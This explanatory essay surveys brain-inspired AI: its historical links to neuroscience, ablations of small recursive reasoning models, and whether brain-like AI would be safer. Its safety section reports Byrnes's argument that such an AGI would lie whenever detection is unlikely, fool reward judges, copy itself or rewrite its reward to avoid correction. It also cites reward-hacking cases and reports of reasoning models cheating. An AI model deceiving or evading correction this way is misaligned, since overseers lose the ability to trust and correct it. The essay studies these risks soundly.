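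Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, also began with biology. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in a cat's visual cortex each responded to light in one small area. They later described other cells that seemed to combine signals from several of these cells. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

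However, these networks use the same detector everywhere in an image, which is one of their most useful features and one the cortex lacks. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If every position had its own detector, the network would learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, but with a shared detector it learns only 25. Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed from one another. The areas they responded to were between 4 and 10 degrees wide, many were lopsided, and 36 of 45 cells responded to only one eye. Fukushima ignored these differences, which made his successors' networks much easier to train.

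Temporal-difference learning has a more tangled history. It is a way to learn a value function, the running estimate that Sutskever thinks emotions may provide in people. After each step, the learner updates its estimate *V* for the situation *s* that it has just left:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s*′ is the new situation, *r* is any reward received on the way, α sets the size of the update, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected.

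Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this approach while trying both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. Psychologists already knew that a dog that links a bell with food can learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if no food follows. The equation explains this because the bell's value passes back to the light. But Sutton and Barto had much the same animal data in 1981, when they published an earlier model, and Sutton set out the general method only in 1988, after years of work on the mathematical problem. The link to the brain came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that cells releasing dopamine behave like the prediction error. They fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Psychology therefore helped to inspire the algorithm, which later helped neuroscientists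 make sense of dopamine.

Experience replay helped DeepMind's DQN program learn to play Atari video games in 2015. DQN stored moments from earlier play and trained on them again in random order, because consecutive moments are so similar that learning from them in sequence is unstable. Hassabis and colleagues say this was "directly inspired" by theories in which the hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. They worked at DeepMind, so they were well placed to know, but they also had reason to emphasise the brain's role. Neuroscience may explain why DeepMind chose the method, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described it, under the same name, in 1992, three years before the best-known version of the hippocampus theory.

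The weakest of these claims concerns attention in transformers, the networks behind LLMs. A transformer calculates how relevant each fragment of text is to the one it is processing, then takes a weighted average of them all. People, by contrast, pay attention to only a few things because they can't process everything at once. Hassabis and colleagues mostly discuss earlier networks, including some that took in one part of an image at a time, much as our eyes do. Shankar and colleagues say transformer attention mirrors processes in the brain. But people can notice a likeness after the fact, so it is not evidence that the brain inspired the design.

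### How much credit the brain deserves

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology, so they can count temporal-difference learning as a contribution to AI. If neuroscience means only the study of cells and circuits, its direct contributions are little more than artificial neurons and the layered design of vision networks.

Sceptics mainly object that nobody can work out an algorithm from recordings of neurons alone. Neuroscientists could recognise a prediction error in the activity of dopamine cells because they already had the equation for it. Neuroscience has likewise borrowed many of its theories from other fields, such as information theory from communications engineering. If this is the usual pattern, collecting more brain data will not produce new AI methods unless someone also has a good idea of what to look for.

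The two sides disagree less about Hassabis and colleagues' advice to use the brain to judge which existing algorithms are worth pursuing. Sceptics can accept that an algorithm looks more promising if it is also found in the brain, and the best example involves dopamine.

Etter acknowledges that attempts to improve AI with ideas from neuroscience have a long history of failure, and says this is often because we understand so little about the brain's computations. That may be true, but it makes the case for brain-inspired AI very hard to refute, because supporters can count successes as evidence and treat failures as reasons to do more neuroscience. We also can't tell from history whether engineers would have found the same ideas without studying brains. Researchers can at least test whether the brain-like parts of a working model do anything useful.

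### A small model with two speeds

A good model for such an experiment appeared in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, describes HRM, a network with only 27 million weights. The paper calls the brain a "compelling blueprint" and points out that the brain's higher areas work on slower timescales than its lower ones.

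HRM has a fast module, L, for detailed work and a slow module, H, for planning. Each keeps a list of numbers, *z*, as its current state. Given a puzzle *x*, the model updates them as follows:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*) at every step

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L) after every *T* steps

In the main experiments, L takes two steps and H takes one, and then the cycle repeats. The model's answer comes from *z*_H. An outer loop feeds both states back in to improve the answer, up to 16 times in all. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the correct answer and adjusts the model's weights before the next attempt.

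The researchers tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 predecessor of the game-based ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. An average online worker solves 77%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

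The brain-inspired design scored almost twice as high as an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21%. But the transformer lacked both the two speeds and the outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which of them had helped.

### Taking the model apart

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI test, investigated HRM's performance in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The foundation tested HRM on puzzles it had kept hidden and called its score of 32% impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

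The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the outer loop and the rest of the training. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may account for some of the remaining gap. Changing the number of attempts had a much larger effect. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives the main figures from this analysis:

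| Feature added | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed hierarchy | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Repeated attempts | 19% | 39% |

On a test of 400 puzzles, the hierarchy's 3.3 points come to about 13 puzzles.

The repeated attempts helped mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts but given only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Wang and colleagues say the brain inspired this part too, because brain rhythms seem to regulate when learning happens. But ARC Prize points out that the approach is similar to the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design that also had a refinement loop and a way to decide when to stop.

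HRM is also less general than its score suggests. It receives an identity number for each puzzle instead of the example grids, so it can attempt only puzzles whose examples were in its training data. When the team trained it on the examples from the test puzzles alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from training on the test puzzles' examples, though it never saw the answers. The figure of 27 million weights also excludes the table that stores what the model learns about each identity number. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, put this table at about 449 million weights.

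### Smaller models with less biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, then simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. It uses one small network for both jobs and has 7 million weights, plus a similar table. In her account, the slow state is just the current answer and the fast state is the reasoning behind it, and a model needs to remember both regardless of how brains work. TRM won first place in the paper awards of that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

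Two changes that made the model less brain-like improved its accuracy. The first was to use one network instead of separate fast and slow ones, which raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 82.4% to 87.4%. The second was to trace errors back through more of the model's steps. HRM traces them back through only the last step of each module, which Wang and colleagues preferred partly because the brain is unlikely to replay a long series of steps in order to learn from it. Jolicoeur-Martineau traced errors back through a whole cycle instead, and TRM's Sudoku accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4%.

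The two speeds were not useless, however. With a single state, TRM's accuracy fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to keep different speeds without separate states. Their model, STRM, has one list of 512 numbers, and each number *s* mixes its old value with the network's latest output *o* at its own fixed rate *a*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × *o*

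The numbers change at rates ranging from 1, which replaces the old value completely, down to 1/49. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. With this range of rates, it solved 91.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 81.9% when every number changed at the same intermediate rate and 55.0% when every number changed completely at each step. That last version solved 99.3% of its training puzzles, so the slow numbers seem to help by discouraging memorisation.

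| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudokus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| STRM | 50.0% | 8.3% | 91.2% |

Working at several speeds, one of the ideas that HRM took from the brain, helps with Sudoku, but it doesn't require a planner and a worker. Engineers had also used the idea before HRM, in a 2014 network called the Clockwork RNN, which updated different groups of its units at different rates.

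It is less clear whether the hierarchy helps language models. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a language model with HRM's design outperformed other networks that reuse their layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) objects that existing comparisons change several things at once. Its experiment kept the size, training budget and number of passes the same, and added only a slow state and its schedule. Scores rose by more than a point on three tests and fell by more than a point on three others, and the model did much worse on a set of mathematics problems. The fast and slow updates shared one network, and the researchers had not finished testing a version with separate modules.

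### A fair test of brain inspiration

Anyone who credits a model's success to a brain-like feature should be able to pass the test that HRM's hierarchy largely failed. They should remove the feature, keep the model's size and training the same, and measure what is lost:

benefit = score with the feature − score without it

This follows the same logic as shuffling the connections in a simulated fly's brain to see whether it still walks. Matching the number of weights is not enough. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model with few weights can still need a lot of computation, because a model that loops uses each weight many times. Researchers should also repeat each run. In one of the STRM experiments, two runs differing only in their random starting point scored 83.4% and 90.5%, a bigger gap than the one ARC Prize found between HRM and the transformer. Researchers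 should test several model sizes too, since Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that a feature that helps a small model may hold back a large one.

Passing would show that the feature is useful. It wouldn't show that engineers needed the brain to think of it.

SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, shows why the test matters. It is a family of language models that turn their internal signals into counts of spikes, loosely like the pulses of living neurons. When a count is zero, suitable hardware can skip the calculation and save energy. This happened for about 69% of the signals. However, the researchers did not train the smaller model, with 7 billion weights, from scratch. They started with the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary LLM from Alibaba, changed its design, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. Alibaba had already trained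 Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion:

18 / (18 + 0.15) ≈ 99%

By this count, about 99% of the training took place before the model had any spikes. SpikingBrain's language ability is therefore very weak evidence that a spiking network can learn language well. Its best-known result, a more than hundredfold speed-up in starting to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens, came mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation and that models without spikes can also use. The spikes could still save energy on specialised chips, but a proper test would compare SpikingBrain with a version that has the same attention and no spikes.

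### When models resemble brains

Some researchers offer a different kind of evidence, which is that artificial networks can predict activity in real brains. To test this, they show the same pictures to an animal and to a network. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that matches each neuron's response:

predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each *a* is the activity of one artificial unit, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and check the predictions on others. Since about 2014, they have found that networks trained only to name objects can predict a good deal of the activity in monkeys' higher visual areas.

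The resemblance between deep networks and the visual cortex is surprising because the networks leave out so much. Shimon Ullman, a vision researcher, calls them a "highly reductionist" way to model the cortex. One likely explanation is that recognising objects is so hard that different learners tend to arrive at similar solutions. In that case, the resemblance comes from learning the same task, and engineers got it without copying it from the brain. The resemblance is still valuable to neuroscientists. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe the excitement about using deep networks as theories of how brains perceive, think and act.

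A resemblance can also have little to do with what makes a model good. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent ways the activity in each of HRM's modules varied, using the participation ratio

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in *k* directions and not at all in others, the ratio is *k*. After training on Sudoku, it was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. An untrained copy showed almost no difference between the two. In the mouse cortex, higher areas also have a larger ratio than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. TRM gives a reason to doubt that the likeness matters much, because it dropped the separate modules and solved many more Sudokus.

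Beyond a certain size, a vision network can behave more like a person without its internal activity becoming more like a brain's, at least as far as current recordings can show. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, at the Swiss university EPFL, studied more than 600 vision models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. As the models grew, their behaviour in recognising objects kept getting closer to people's, but their match with recorded brain activity improved at first and then levelled off. If brain-like processing were what made vision networks good, that match should have kept improving as the networks got better.

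## Would brain-like AI be safer?

Some people back brain-like AI because they expect it to be safer, whether or not it is the fastest route to AGI. They hope a machine built like a person would care about what people care about, or at least make mistakes that people can anticipate. Critics reply that people are safe to live with mainly because of their social instincts, and that engineers could copy the brain's ability to learn without copying these instincts.

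### The hope for a human-like mind

McCaleb gives safety as one reason for Astera's programme. He writes that nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values when circumstances change. He expects the brain's principles to lead to AI that is "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But this similarity doesn't guarantee shared values, since con artists also think and perceive much as other people do.

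Zeng Yi, who thinks AI must mirror the brain to be truly beneficial, also works on values directly. In a paper from his laboratory, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) want to make artificial agents altruistic through imagination and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. But backers may not all mean the same thing by human values. Hannas and colleagues report that the Chinese government sponsors research on giving AI values, partly so that advanced AI reflects the needs of the state as well as the people.

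The most detailed case for brain-like AI on safety grounds is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Zador and Marblestone. They point out that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean, and cooperate. People also wage war and favour their own group, so the roadmap recommends copying selected features rather than whole human characters.

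It evaluates eight proposals. Two would simulate a brain and body, either from detailed biology or by training a network to predict recorded brain activity and behaviour. Four others would copy the reliability of the senses, train existing AI on brain recordings, build programs that reason as psychologists think people do, or use neuroscientists' tools to look inside artificial networks. Another would put artificial animals through simulated evolution, in which they learn to move, then compete, then cooperate. Its supporters call this "AI domestication", because dogs get along with people partly thanks to social circuits that both species have. The eighth is to work out what the brain rewards.

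Some evidence suggests that copying the senses helps. An attacker can make an image-recognition network mistake a chihuahua for a microwave by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. In one experiment, researchers trained a network so that its internal activity resembled recordings from about 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and its accuracy on noisy pictures rose by 22.5%. But most such studies compare the result only with a network that has no other protection. Mineault and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. Under attack, an ordinary network got 45% of answers right, one that had learned to match the stand-in's internal activity got 62%, and one trained directly on examples of attacks, a standard engineering method, got 68%.

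### Working out what the brain rewards

If engineers knew what the brain rewards, they could give an AI the drives behind cooperation and leave out those behind aggression. The brain's rewards are more complicated than the single score that most reinforcement learning uses. People have separate drives for food, sleep, affection and much else, and many of these fade once satisfied. Water, for example, is very rewarding only when a person is thirsty.

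Mineault and colleagues think fading rewards could prevent the disaster in a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything on Earth into them. An AI that lost interest after a while would have less reason to do this. But one that wanted only a thousand paper clips might still seize resources to make sure nobody could take its clips away.

One way to find the brain's rewards uses the dopamine cells that seem to signal the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. Rearranging the formula for that error, δ, gives the reward:

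*r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′)

where *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the estimated values of the old and new situations. Researchers can record δ, and because each error also changes *V*, a long enough recording could let them estimate *V* too. They could then calculate *r* and see which events the brain treats as rewarding in themselves. In practice this is much harder, because dopamine cells carry several kinds of signal, which change over time and with the animal's state.

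Songbirds show that a brain can also learn new rewards from others. A young bird memorises an adult's song, and while it practises, its dopamine cells fire more when the song comes out better than expected. People might pick up aesthetic and cultural values in a similar way.

Brain recordings may not be enough to identify the brain's goals. Researchers compared a language model trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. The two models were equally good at predicting how English-only speakers' brains responded to podcasts, so the recordings couldn't show which goal was closer to the brain's. Scientists also know much more about the reward circuits for food than about those for affection, parental care and other social drives, which matter most for safety.

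### Bostrom's warning

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that work on brain emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", or brain-inspired AI, before it produced a working emulation. He considered this route undesirable because engineers could succeed by copying from the brain without fully understanding what they had built.

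An emulation project could therefore increase the danger even if the finished emulation would be safe. Astera and Flourish study brains in order to build AI, so the spillover is their goal. Astera also plans to share its findings openly, so less careful developers could use them.

But Bostrom was comparing neuromorphic AI with AI designed from mathematical first principles. People might be able to prove theorems about how such AI would behave. Companies build LLMs instead, and nobody fully understands those either. His objection is still a reason for caution, but it no longer shows that brain-like AI would be worse than the main alternative.

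Bostrom also had doubts about emulation itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, lists three possible advantages. People would find an emulation's behaviour familiar, it would have human values, and the change to a world with superhuman AI might be slower. But a modified emulation's behaviour would be less familiar, an emulation might be accurate enough to do useful work before it was accurate enough to keep the original person's values, and the change might not be slower. Emulations might also build a different kind of AI, which would bring a second period of danger. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first change, but he wasn't sure that it would reduce the total risk.

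*NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. That is the right comparison, but being safer helps only if emulation arrives in time.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes makes the strongest argument against borrowing the brain's learning methods alone. He is not an outsider to the field, since the introduction to Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) describes him as a safety researcher at Astera. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that a brain-like AGI would by default treat people as things to use. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) His reasoning goes roughly like this:

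1. A reward function, which programmers write in code, scores what happens.
2. Like the car in LeCun's plan, the AI uses a world model to choose the actions with the best predicted score. This lets it do things that nobody has shown it how to do.
3. Watching people adds to its knowledge but not to its goals. If it sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream. It will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream or something that ice cream would help it get.
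4. It therefore treats people like any other complicated part of its surroundings. It helps them when helping leads to reward, and deceives them when deception leads to more.

Understanding people better would not make the AI kinder. It could use that knowledge to harm them, just as hunters work out what an animal wants so they can kill it.

The obvious remedy is to penalise lying, but a reward function that sees only behaviour can punish only the lies it detects. Suppose a successful lie gains the AI 1 point and getting caught costs it 10. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the average gain from lying is

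(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*

The AI therefore gains by lying whenever *p* is below about 9%. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at finding lies that nobody will catch. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making someone happy might drug them. Programmers could instead train a network to judge behaviour as people would, but Byrnes expects a powerful AI to find ways to fool that network too. Programmers could also correct the AI after a bad action, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward function.

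Simple learning programs have often found loopholes of this kind. One that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. These cases are good evidence that programs exploit badly chosen rewards, but they don't show that a more capable AI would plot against people.

People learn from rewards too, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which make us care about other people's feelings and approval for their own sake. He thinks these instincts respond to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour, which could explain why someone can feel guilty about a lie nobody discovers. He guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and following norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is one of his main research interests. He is more hopeful than some other pessimists because engineers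 could write an AI's innate drives directly, whereas ours arose through natural selection.

A small experiment supports the distinction between understanding and caring. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), simple simulated agents learned to keep their own internal state in balance and could share food. They shared reliably only when a partner's state directly affected their own; seeing that the partner was in need was not enough. But the researchers built in that link and gave the agents direct access to each other's internal states. People have to infer someone's feelings from a face or a voice, and the experiment does not show how the brain turns those inferences into concern.

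### What each kind of copy would inherit

"Brain-like" can describe machines with very different motives, depending on what engineers copy:

| What engineers copy | Where the machine's motives would come from |
|---|---|
| A whole brain, accurately | The person whose brain it was, including that person's faults |
| The brain's learning methods | The reward function that engineers write |
| The learning methods and a human upbringing | The same reward function, applied to experience of people |
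| The learning methods and human social instincts | Those instincts, along with any other drives that engineers include |
| Human writing, as in LLMs | Imitation of people, modified by later training |

An emulation is the kind of brain-like AI most likely to have human values, but it has to be very accurate. A small dose of a drug can change someone's mood and judgment, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might have the original person's memories but a different character.

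Upbringing alone would not make a machine kind. Children learn their society's customs from the people around them, but Byrnes says they do so because they are born wanting to fit in. He says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others tend to make them better at faking empathy. This is only suggestive, since psychopaths may differ from other people in several ways, but it counts against the idea that any learner would become kind if raised well. BIGAI's virtual girl, Tong Tong, tidies up because her builders gave her values to start with.

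LLMs acquire human norms in a way that brains cannot. Training a model to predict a polite reply also makes it more likely to write one. In people, predicting what someone will say and speaking are separate processes, and Byrnes thinks people imitate one another only when they want to. He therefore accepts that the LLMs of 2025 were mostly not scheming. He worries more about reinforcement learning that rewards success however it is achieved, and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

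A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked why an LLM that starts with human norms couldn't learn from experience, as people do, without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make scientific progress there, they would have to keep the ideas that worked and discard the rest. He expects this selection to gradually replace what they had learned from human writing.

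An LLM could lose its norms as it keeps learning, because new training can erase what a network learned earlier. Those norms are stored in the same weights that further training would change, whereas a person's social instincts come from genes that learning does not rewrite. But an AGI would not need to learn on its own for thousands of years, and engineers could keep mixing human examples into its training.

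They could do the same with a brain-like system. Byrnes assumes a learner that does not imitate people the way LLMs do. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain from an ordinary LLM, so the model started with whatever norms that LLM had learned from text. His argument is strongest against a brain-like AI that learns everything through its own experience and rewards.

No brain-like AI is capable enough to test the argument that such systems would be safer. The Thousand Brains Project's Monty can recognise a mug, but it has no social drives and no other agents to deceive. So far, the evidence comes from image networks, game-playing programs, simple simulated agents and people. A better test would be to train two copies of a brain-like learner in a world with other agents, and give only one copy a proposed set of social instincts. If the instincts work, that copy should keep treating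 the other agents well even when it could gain by cheating them and its training would not detect the cheating.
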